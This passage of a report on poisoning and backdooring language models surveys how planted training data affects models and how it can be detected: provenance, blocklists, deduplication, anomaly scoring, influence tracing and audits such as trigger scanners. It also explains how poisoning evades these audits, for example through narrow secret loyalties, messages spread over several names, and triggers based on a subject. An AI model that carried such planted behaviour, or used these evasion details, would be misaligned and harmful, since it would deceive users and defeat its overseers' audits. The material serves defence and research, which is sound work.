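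Stopping training early is another option, since a model learns its ordinary tasks sooner than the planted behaviour. Training for two epochs instead of ten lowered the James Bond error rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the error rate to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Few developers would accept either loss of accuracy to guard against an attack they have no evidence of.

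The largest difference in *PoisonForge* was between two methods of fine-tuning. Most of its models were trained with LoRA, a popular method that needs less compute and trains a small set of extra parameters while leaving the model's own unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training adjusted all the parameters. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the planted signal in fewer parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, which could account for much of the gap, given how much the learning rate mattered in the James Bond experiments.

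Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters isn't a reliable defence. When Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca this way, 52 planted examples were enough to make 40% of its answers about Biden negative.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

The studies disagree, partly because they planted different behaviours.

| Study | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 770 million to 11 billion | False positive labels | More susceptible |
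| Wan and colleagues | 770 million to 11 billion | Worthless output | Less susceptible at 11 billion |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Brand name | More susceptible |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | 350 million to 6.7 billion | Refusals | Middle size learned fastest |
| Yan and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Negative opinions | Little change |
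| Fu and colleagues | 500 million to 32 billion | Names, through preference data | Depends on the model family |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Harmful answers, political bias, insecure code | More susceptible, except in one family |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | Names and categories | No significant relationship |

Bowen and colleagues designed their study to settle whether a model's size affects how easily it can be poisoned. They note that the James Bond experiments covered only three sizes from one family and had no error bars. They tested 24 open models from eight families, with 0% to 2% of the examples poisoned. Larger models learned the planted behaviour significantly faster overall, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, where larger models seemed more resistant. They don't know why. They call the evidence for a size effect suggestive but inconclusive in the test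 where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year.

The results from preference data look more like noise than a contrary trend. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions was 8.0 points at 500 million parameters, 78.3 at 14 billion and 54.0 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 66.9 points at 7 billion to 12.0 at 13 billion. Changing the trigger could move the increase for one model from 6 points to 97, so differences between model sizes aren't very informative when only one trigger is tested.

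*PoisonForge* seems to contradict Bowen and colleagues more directly. Across 864 combinations of model, task and content, the correlation between model size and success was only 0.05 after allowing for the other factors, which could easily be chance. But this calculation sorts the models into three broad size groups and mixes five families. Among the Qwen-2 models alone, the average success rate on poems rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. One family on one task can't prove a trend, but these figures are closer to Bowen and colleagues' finding than to no relationship.

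Larger models are therefore not reliably safer, and they may well be more likely to pick up slanted opinions and inserted names. If a developer checks a doubtful dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it first, and that model behaves normally, a larger one may still pick up what was planted.

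## Screening data before training

A trial run on a small model can miss planted behaviour that a larger model would learn, so a developer also needs ways to examine the documents. These range from keeping a list of sources, which takes almost no effort, to tracing a model's answers back to individual documents, which requires a trained model and a lot of computing power.

### Recording where each document came from

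A provenance record gives a document's source and when the developer obtained it. If a source later comes under suspicion, the developer can use these records to find and remove every document from it without searching the whole collection, but the records don't detect planted text themselves.

Official guidance now recommends keeping such records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security* (2025), according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). It covers how to protect the data used to train and run AI systems. According to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025), its first recommendation is to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to keep a provenance database with a cryptographic signature, which reveals any later tampering.

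*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, goes into more detail. AI News reports that it requires developers who train on public data to record the data's web address and when they acquired it, so that investigators can later check whether someone poisoned the model. The UK government will update its own code of practice to match the standard, according to WiredGov.

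Source records for a billion documents, at 100 bytes each, take up 100 gigabytes, far less than the text itself. Neither a signature nor a matching hash can show that a page was free of planted text when the crawler copied it, and a page's web address doesn't identify who commented on it. Developers who train on datasets compiled by others depend on the records the compilers kept. If developers use a model to rewrite pages, they need to attach each page's original address to the new text.

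### Blocking known sources, and the case of TildeOpen

Blocking websites by address takes little computing and works no matter how well the planted text is written. It suits mass publishers such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, where each blocked address could remove thousands of articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigators who counted more than 190 websites in the network and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. However, blocklists miss new websites, and a claim stays in the data if an unblocked site repeats it.

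TildeOpen is a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde and described in a March 2026 paper. Its developers filtered state propaganda out of the training data, and they believe they were the first to do so in this way. They examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language, then removed blacklisted domains in every language, including outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator.

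The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Bergmanis and colleagues filtered it by subject. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, then removed clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Several bodies decided what counted as propaganda. The Council of the European Union chose the outlets to sanction, the Latvian regulator chose others, and the developers describe complying with those decisions as a legal obligation. The developers also used their own lists of domains, and they alone chose which subjects to remove from the Russian text. They argue that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights,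 so Russian pages on these subjects disproportionately give the state's view. They saw no need for the same filter in other languages, where people can publish opposing views.

That is a reasonable argument for treating the Russian text with suspicion, but a subject filter can't separate propaganda from criticism of it. A cluster about the war could include reporting by exiled Russian journalists and posts by Russian-speaking Ukrainians. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, including from forums. Filtering can also make planted text more effective, because if few Russian pages on a subject remain, a planted claim that gets past the filter has less honest text to compete with.

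Nobody knows how well the filter worked. The developers tested the finished model's grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation but did not formally evaluate its safety or bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They say that most bias tests exist only in English or a few other languages and that repeating the training without the filter would have cost too much. They could have checked the filter more cheaply by training two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered Russian text, and asking both the same questions about the war.

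### Separating comments from the page

Planted comments sit on ordinary pages, so blocking whole sites is a poor defense against them. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from the main text, then deleting them or filtering them more strictly. Unlike a filter that scores whole pages, separate extraction would catch even fluent praise for a brand, because it doesn't depend on the comment's wording.

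Filtering out comment sections should be practical for much of the web. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, 85.2% ran on WordPress, a common publishing system, so rules written for WordPress would cover most of them. The rules would miss comment sections built with unfamiliar software, as well as text planted in sponsored articles or on websites the attacker owns.

The main drawback of deleting user-written text is that it removes genuine discussion. Users write nearly everything on a forum or question-and-answer site, so almost nothing would be left. A developer could instead keep such text but give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, as the paper also suggests.

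A developer can also compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag the page if it has gained user comments. This would catch a comment recommending Calder printers under an article that nobody had discussed for ten years. It would also flag every busy news story, so a new comment is weak evidence unless similar ones appear on many unrelated sites at about the same time. The comparison can't catch comments that were already there at the first crawl, and many pages won't have an earlier copy because Common Crawl's monthly snapshots overlap so little.

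Graf and colleagues propose these measures without testing them, so there are no error rates for any of them.

### Removing near-duplicates

An attacker who posts the same text thousands of times may lose most of the copies when the developer removes duplicates, depending on how much text the filter compares at a time. In the HALFLIFE test, a filter that compared whole documents did not affect how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different page.

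TildeOpen's developers checked for duplicates one paragraph at a time. Their software splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them have appeared before. This should catch a comment pasted under a thousand different articles, even with a few words changed, but it wouldn't catch comments that make the same claim in different words.

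Comparing this much text also takes a lot of computing power. The English text was too large for the software, so Bergmanis and colleagues relied on whatever duplicates the original compilers had removed, and they compared French and German text only within each source. Duplicates also got through in smaller languages. One Estonian medical document appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in the translation data, with translations in other languages. A campaign that publishes one article in dozens of languages would be just as hard to remove this way.

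### Scoring documents, and the base-rate problem

Anomaly detectors score each document by how unusual it is, using a measure such as perplexity, and flag those above a threshold. They easily catch strings of random characters but often miss fluent claims. Their biggest difficulty is that planted text is so rare.

Suppose a collection of one billion documents includes 250 planted ones, and a detector catches 90% of planted documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest ones. These rates are invented, and generous. The detector finds

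$$0.9 \times 250 = 225$$

planted documents, along with

$$0.001 \times 999{,}999{,}750 \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

honest ones. About one flagged document in 4,400 is planted. At a minute per document, one person would need more than nine years of full-time work to read them all.

The sum changes completely if the developer knows what to look for. Suppose all the planted documents concern one brand, which 100,000 documents mention, or come from one website with 2,000 pages. The same detector then gives these results:

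| Documents searched | Planted documents found | False alarms | Share of flagged documents that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection (1 billion) | 225 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Those that mention the brand (100,000) | 225 | 100 | 69% |
| Those from the website (2,000) | 225 | 2 | 99% |

The middle row probably understates the false alarms, because honest praise for a brand resembles planted praise. But even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the honest documents about the brand, the developer would have about 5,200 documents to read, or roughly two weeks' work. A complaint that a chatbot keeps recommending one printer can therefore help more than a better detector. Developers can't narrow the search this way for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

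The base-rate problem is much worse for an investigator who needs to identify the planted documents than for a developer who only wants to remove them and can spare some other text. The developer can delete everything the detector flags, which removes 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 planted documents. That is well below the 100 that failed to produce gibberish in any of the models Souly and colleagues trained.

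Real detectors, however, are less accurate. The filter that Wan and colleagues used on fine-tuning data had to discard 6.3% of the dataset to remove half of the planted examples. At that rate, it would discard 63 million documents out of a billion. Legitimate documents that look unusual also tend to share a trait, such as a dialect or technical vocabulary, so deleting them could make the model noticeably worse at one kind of text.

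### Planted text that looks harmless one document at a time

Searching the training data for the unwanted output can miss planted text, as Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier*. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They chose secret prompts and responses made of random tokens, then produced other text that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secrets would. They added only this other text to the training data.

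The models, which had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, learned the secrets anyway, from planted text that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The researchers checked how often the correct response tokens were among the model's most probable guesses. For the largest model, the chance that one trained without the planted text would do as well was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard tests didn't change significantly. Putting the secrets directly into the data worked better, but anyone who searched for them would have found them.

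The planted text in this experiment was a jumble of unrelated words and the behaviour it taught was harmless, though Graf and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that benign-looking text can teach malicious behaviour. Bouaziz and colleagues report that a standard quality classifier rated all of this text low quality. They also say that a perplexity filter would remove it, but the average perplexity they give is 8.6, far below the 100 that Zhang and colleagues used to identify gibberish. The figure may be a logarithm, but if it isn't, a perplexity filter would probably let the text through.

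There is better evidence that harmless-looking examples can change a model's behavior. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 studies, cites work in which innocent-looking questions and answers were enough to plant a backdoor. The brand comments in Graf and colleagues' experiments are a simpler case. One of them praises Citroen's suspension and comfortable interiors, as any driver might. No filter could fairly reject it, yet many such comments together shifted the base models' preferences.

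A filter that scores one document at a time therefore can't detect this kind of planting, however accurate it is. The developer has to look at documents in groups and check how many make the same claim, how many independent sites they come from and whether they appeared at around the same time. Provenance records make these checks possible. The results still need judgement, because a good new printer would also produce a burst of similar praise.

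### Tracing an answer back to training documents

When a trained model gives a suspicious answer, a developer can try to find the training documents that caused it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes, but this takes one training run per document. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says that methods requiring repeated retraining are infeasible even for moderately sized models.

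Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training document *z* and an answer *q*, the estimate is

$$\text{influence}(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here *L* is the loss, and its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable. *H* describes how the loss curves around the model's current parameters and corrects the comparison for that curvature. *H* is impossible to calculate exactly for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

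In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the documents these methods select are relevant. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. For cases that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

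For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the pattern. But for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

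This is discouraging for anyone tracing a promoted message, because such a message resembles a fact more than a grammatical pattern. Keyword search is a good first step, since it takes little compute and an attacker who promotes a brand usually has to name it. Influence functions might help more when the planted text never states the message, as in *Winter Soldier*, because they compare the same kind of gradients that Bouaziz and colleagues used to create that text. However, Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test them on planted text.

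Large training sets are also harder to screen. Sindlinger and colleagues trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens and scored samples of about 5 million sentences, and their project still took 1,730 hours of GPU time. If a collection of one billion documents contained 250 planted ones, a random sample of 5 million would include only one or two of them. The developer would have to choose the sample by topic or source, which again requires already suspecting something.

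Even if a trace finds every document that states a planted claim, deleting them might not fully remove the claim's effect. Removing the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact lowered the Wikipedia model's score on those facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The search probably missed some supporting sentences, and the model could have guessed some answers or worked them out from related text.

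Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in tracing could lead to unwarranted blame, which matters if a developer intends to accuse a website or a contractor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that an investigator could also choose a method that supports a conclusion already reached. Before accusing anyone, the developer should check that a second method picks out the same documents, then train a small model with and without them to see whether the behaviour changes.

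## Auditing a finished model for a promoted message

An organisation that buys or downloads a finished model usually can't screen the training data, because the developer hasn't released it. The organisation can still test the model for a promoted message. How much the test reveals depends on the auditor's access, especially whether the auditor has an earlier version of the model to compare with.

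### What the auditor has to work with

Any auditor can send questions and read the answers, as a user would. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which can show that a model has come to favour a brand before its answers visibly change. An auditor with the model files can run the model without the provider's limits and inspect its weights (parameters).

Comparing a finished model with its base model helps an auditor at every level of access. The finished model's answers alone can show that it often praises Calder printers, but not whether fine-tuning caused this. The comparison works only for text planted during fine-tuning, because if the text was planted in the pretraining data, the base model will have much the same preference. The auditor would then need to compare the finished model with another developer's model, which will also differ for many reasons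 unrelated to planted text.

The auditor also has to know that the base model is genuine. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, because testing can't verify a file's identity, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Comparing a model with a trusted original can also reveal some tampering. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that such edits show up as large changes to a few weights, but that detecting them reliably requires the original. This comparison would probably miss planted training data, which changes weights broadly, as legitimate fine-tuning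 does.

### How many answers to sample

Suppose a model shows the planted behaviour in a share *p* of its answers to a certain kind of request. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent answers is

$$P(\text{seen at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers, a 95% chance of seeing it requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

or 59 answers. The number rises quickly for rarer behaviour.

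| Share of answers with the behaviour | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fifty-nine clean answers don't prove that a model is clean. A test of that size would miss a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers about one time in 20, and it would miss rarer behaviours more often. The requests also have to be of the right kind, since even a thousand questions about history wouldn't expose a model that promotes a town only in its poems. Covering 141 kinds of request with 59 answers each takes 8,319 answers.

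A single sighting is strong evidence only when the content is out of place, such as a printer brand in a poem. For questions about printers, the auditor has to compare rates, such as the suspect model's 30% and the clean model's 25% in the earlier Calder example. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each model is about

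$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.75\,]}{(0.30-0.25)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

If Calder appeared in 60% of the suspect model's answers, about 30 answers from each model would be enough. Detecting a small preference therefore takes many samples, even when the auditor already suspects the brand.

### Finding the affected task and the planted words

*Localize-and-Detect*, a method Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, is for an auditor who has no particular brand or subject in mind. It searches for task-level poisoning, in which a certain type of request triggers the planted content. The auditor needs outputs from the fine-tuned model and its base model, but not the weights or the training data.

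The auditor starts with a list of tasks the model might perform. Sun and colleagues used 141, including verse writing and dialogue summaries, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues every prompt for up to 64 tokens. The base and fine-tuned models then both read the resulting text, and the auditor records the probabilities each gives to the next token at every position. Since the text is identical, any difference in the probabilities comes from the fine-tuning.

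The size of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the fine-tuned model's set of probabilities, *Q* the base model's, and *M* the average of the two, it is

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 when the models agree completely and 0.69 when they have no likely token in common.

Suppose someone has poisoned a company's fine-tuning data so that the model mentions Calder printers in short verses. At one point in a verse, the base model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "Calder" practically none, while the fine-tuned model gives each of them 0.3. Both leave 0.4 for everything else, which can count as a single token here. The averages are 0.45 for "river" and 0.15 for "Calder", so

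$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.15}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.45}\right) \approx 0.13$$

The auditor averages this over all positions and prompts for a task, ranks the tasks and keeps the top three. In the example, these might be product descriptions (0.09), verses (0.07) and meeting summaries (0.06). The poisoned task may not rank first, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model.

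Next, the auditor collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and searches them for repeated strings of one to six words. A string counts only if it appears in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. Strings copied from the prompt don't count. If the most common remaining string appears in at least 60% of the answers, or 54 of the 90, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned.

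In the example, "river" appears in 70 of the fine-tuned model's 90 verses, but the auditor discards it because the base model uses it too. "Calder" appears in 63 of the verses and in none of the base model's. The most common new phrase in the product descriptions, "built to last", appears in only 31 of 90. The auditor therefore reports that the model is poisoned and names verse writing as the task and "Calder" as the promoted word.

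### Results on 216 poisoned models

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 108 Qwen models with 7 billion. They trained each one on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 planted ones. The audit both classified the model as poisoned and identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models, or 54% overall.

Most of the attacks the audit missed were weak. In 55 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of the relevant answers. The audit caught 45 of the other 53. That most misses were weak is partly true by definition, since the researchers used 60% both as the detection threshold and as the minimum for a successful attack. A company would also want to know about a chatbot that inserts one brand into 40% of its answers, but the audit would often class that model as clean.

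The method is limited by its threshold, not by the number of answers. With 90 answers, an auditor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time, but the audit ignores it because 5% is below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more models. When the researchers supplied the right task, 64 of the Llama models reached the 60% threshold, while 77 scored above 48.9%, the highest score in 430 tests of clean models. Those 430 tests may understate the false alarms, though, because a clean model scored 74% on another task that the ranking had selected.

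How often the search succeeded also depended on what the attacker had planted. These are the results for the Llama models when the researchers supplied the right task:

| Setting (36 models each) | Poisoned models detected |
|---|---|
| Same word or name in every planted answer | 22 |
| Same sentence in every planted answer | 25 |
| Varying members of a category | 17 |
| 10 planted examples | 15 |
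| 30 planted examples | 24 |
| 50 planted examples | 25 |
| Short verse | 31 |
| Turn in a dialogue | 28 |
| Long narrative | 5 |

Planting more examples also made the poisoned task easier to locate. The ranking put it in the top three for 18 of 36 models with 10 planted examples and for 30 of 36 with 50. Categories are harder to detect because no single string becomes common. The search had little to find for long narratives because only three of the 36 narrative attacks succeeded. Doubling the maximum answer length to 1,024 tokens raised the number of narrative models detected from 5 to 11, but also doubled the computing time.

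The audit may return a string other than the promoted message. One model had learned to mention Central American countries in its verses, but "Costa Rica" appeared in 52% of them, below the threshold. The audit caught this model because 74% of the verses contained "shiny", a word from three of the ten planted examples. The audit's first suggestion exactly matched the planted content for only 12 of the 72 Llama models with a fixed word, name or sentence. Auditors should therefore read the answers that triggered an alarm as well as the suggested string.

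The audit raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs. On another 48 clean models, it raised one or two false alarms per run. The false alarms that recurred came from ordinary wording that the models had picked up from fine-tuning on clean data, such as "make sure" in dialogue summaries. Anyone reading those summaries could dismiss the alarm at once, but it would be harder to dismiss if the repeated word were the name of a company that legitimately appeared in the fine-tuning data.

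Both parts of the method are necessary. When Sun and colleagues skipped the ranking and searched all 141 tasks, the search raised false alarms on 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the 108 Llama models. When they left out the comparison with the base model's answers, the search detected 107 poisoned models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones.

### Where the comparison fails

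The audit depends on having the right task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found planted content, because those models also produced that content on other tasks. An auditor should therefore list the tasks the model will perform in use rather than rely on a standard research collection.

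Broad fine-tuning can hide the poisoned task among the changes that ordinary examples cause. The main experiments used ordinary examples from 20 tasks, and the audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 40 or 100 tasks from the same collection, it did so for at most 2 of 12. Keeping the top ten tasks instead of three restored the result to 8, but generating answers took 3.3 times as much computation. In the main experiments, keeping ten tasks also led to false alarms on three of eight clean models.

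The wording of the test prompts also affects the audit's results. The standard prompts used the same instructions as the training examples. When the instructions were reworded, the planted content appeared less often, and the audit named the right task for 34 Llama models instead of 55. Real users would also use their own wording, so the drop partly reflects a weaker attack, not only a weaker audit.

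The search ignores any word the base model already uses, which is its most serious limitation for brands. One poisoned model mentioned "Birds" in 92% of its verses, but the audit missed it because the base model's verses also contained the word. Similarly, a clean model asked to recommend a printer will name HP and Epson. If fine-tuning data made it name HP twice as often, the search would discard "HP" as normal. *Localize-and-Detect* therefore suits content that doesn't belong in an answer. To find a slant toward a brand the model would normally name, an auditor has to compare rates of mention, as in the Calder calculation.

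The ranking could still help find the subject of such a slant. Sun and colleagues tried it on models poisoned with virtual prompt injection, the attack that made Alpaca hostile to Joe Biden. The ranking put the affected subject first among 14 groups of prompts for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight pairs of clean models. They didn't test whether the search for repeated strings would then reveal the slant.

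An attacker can also evade the search by spreading the message over several names. Twelve attacks that varied the wording in this way all had less effect than the originals, and the audit detected the two that still succeeded. But an earlier attack that rotated through five names was still effective, and the audit missed it. A search that grouped words by meaning might find it.

Access to the weights didn't improve the audit. When the researchers ranked tasks by changes in the models' internal activity, the right task was in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when they ranked by token probabilities. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a reference raised this to all 108, but an auditor would need a clean model trained on the same task. Using only the five most likely tokens at each position worked as well as using the full token probabilities.

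### Reconstructing a trigger phrase

To confirm a backdoor, an auditor needs to find its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that finds triggers without a base model or any knowledge of the planted behaviour. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a chatbot available only through a provider's service.

The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model generates both a request and a response. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce planted examples this way, including the trigger, and in one set of 12 models they reproduced the planted examples more precisely than clean ones.

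It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests them as possible triggers. Each candidate goes in front of a few ordinary prompts and receives a score based on three signs:

$$\text{score} = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low score makes a candidate suspicious, and the constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. Attention determines how much one token influences the processing of another. A trigger lowers the attention term because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and it falls when the trigger leaves the model with only one likely response. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

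Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five misses, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models trained on a harder behaviour, writing insecure code after a date. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

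These results cover a narrow range of backdoors. The 41 models came from several families and had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, but they all had the same trigger and the same response. Planted examples made up half of the training set of about 2,600, which made them easier to memorise. A model trained on billions of web pages might not leak 250 planted ones. Partial triggers may also work less well after further training, since Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to a trigger soon stopped activating their backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences and warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

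### Why the trigger scanner misses task-level poisoning

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, and it detected none of them. In the scanner's final test, the median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones, both below the 0.5 needed for an alarm. The scanner also detected only two of the four models that did have a trigger phrase, though four models are too few to contradict Microsoft's results.

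The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 poisoned models, and for seven of them the planted content itself was among the ten best candidates. It failed at the final test, which puts a candidate in front of unrelated questions to see whether it causes the planted behaviour. For example, a model that mentions Guatemala in its verses might produce the candidate "Guatemala". Putting that word before a question about the capital of France changes little, because the word is a result of the planted behaviour, which is triggered by a request for a verse.

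The leaked text could still be useful to an auditor who reads it. If a place name recurs in text the model writes without a prompt, the auditor could look for the kind of request that produces the name. This would take judgement, because most of the strings the scanner extracted from these models were generic or simply described the task.

Triggers that consist of a subject or an attitude may not leak often enough to be detected. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was a plain question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled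 less widely than Microsoft's scanner does, so this isn't a direct test of the scanner.

Knowing the planted behaviour doesn't reliably reveal the subject that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger, using the model's internal activity. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching for a known kind of harm

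An auditor may know what to worry about, such as hostility towards a certain person, without having a base model or the training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created roughly 800 backdoored models to test what an auditor can do in this position. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and covered four kinds of planted behaviour: no longer refusing harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, giving gloomy answers to ordinary questions, and speaking badly of one person.

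To find the trigger for a behaviour that had one, the researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated methods, which adjust the input step by step towards the unwanted behaviour, never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found strings that break a model's safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

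The simple search would be less successful in a real audit because the researchers always included the true trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. An auditor could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase of several words. Even this limited search requires about 3.6 million answers (24,000 × 150).

False hits are also common. On one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced these hits by measuring how strongly the model's parameters tie an input to the behaviour. They compared this quantity, *σ*₁, with and without each candidate:

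$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with candidate})}{\sigma_1(\text{without candidate})}$$

A planted trigger usually lowered the ratio more than a string that merely got past the safety rules. Removing candidates with a ratio above 0.80 got rid of most false hits and kept nearly all the true triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so an auditor should treat either figure as a rough guide.

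The models that spoke badly of one person, Elon Musk, come closest to promoting a message. Any discussion of him triggered the behaviour, so there was no special phrase to find. In the most successful version at each model size, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative.

An auditor who suspected the right target could find this quickly. If 55% of answers about the target are negative, four answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one negative one. The auditor would also need to ask about similar people, because an honest model may criticise a controversial person too. Without a suspect, the auditor has to work through a list of people. Four answers about each of 1,000 people is only 4,000 answers, which is manageable, but a slant in 5% of answers would take 59,000 to detect with the same probability. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger,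 2026) found that when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, black-box audits, which use only a model's outputs, missed planted loyalties that activate only under narrow conditions.

Planted behaviour can spread to similar names, which makes it easier to find. In one model, the planted trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, but phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore test a few well-known members of each group before testing everyone in it.

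Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Planted negativity raised some of these scores by up to 10%, while average scores across four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. But they compared against clean models with matching fine-tuning, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. Without that comparison, an unusual score could just as easily come from honest training.

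### Reading a trigger from the weights

Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights, and an auditor with the base model can look for a trigger there without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published such a method in November 2026. It begins by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

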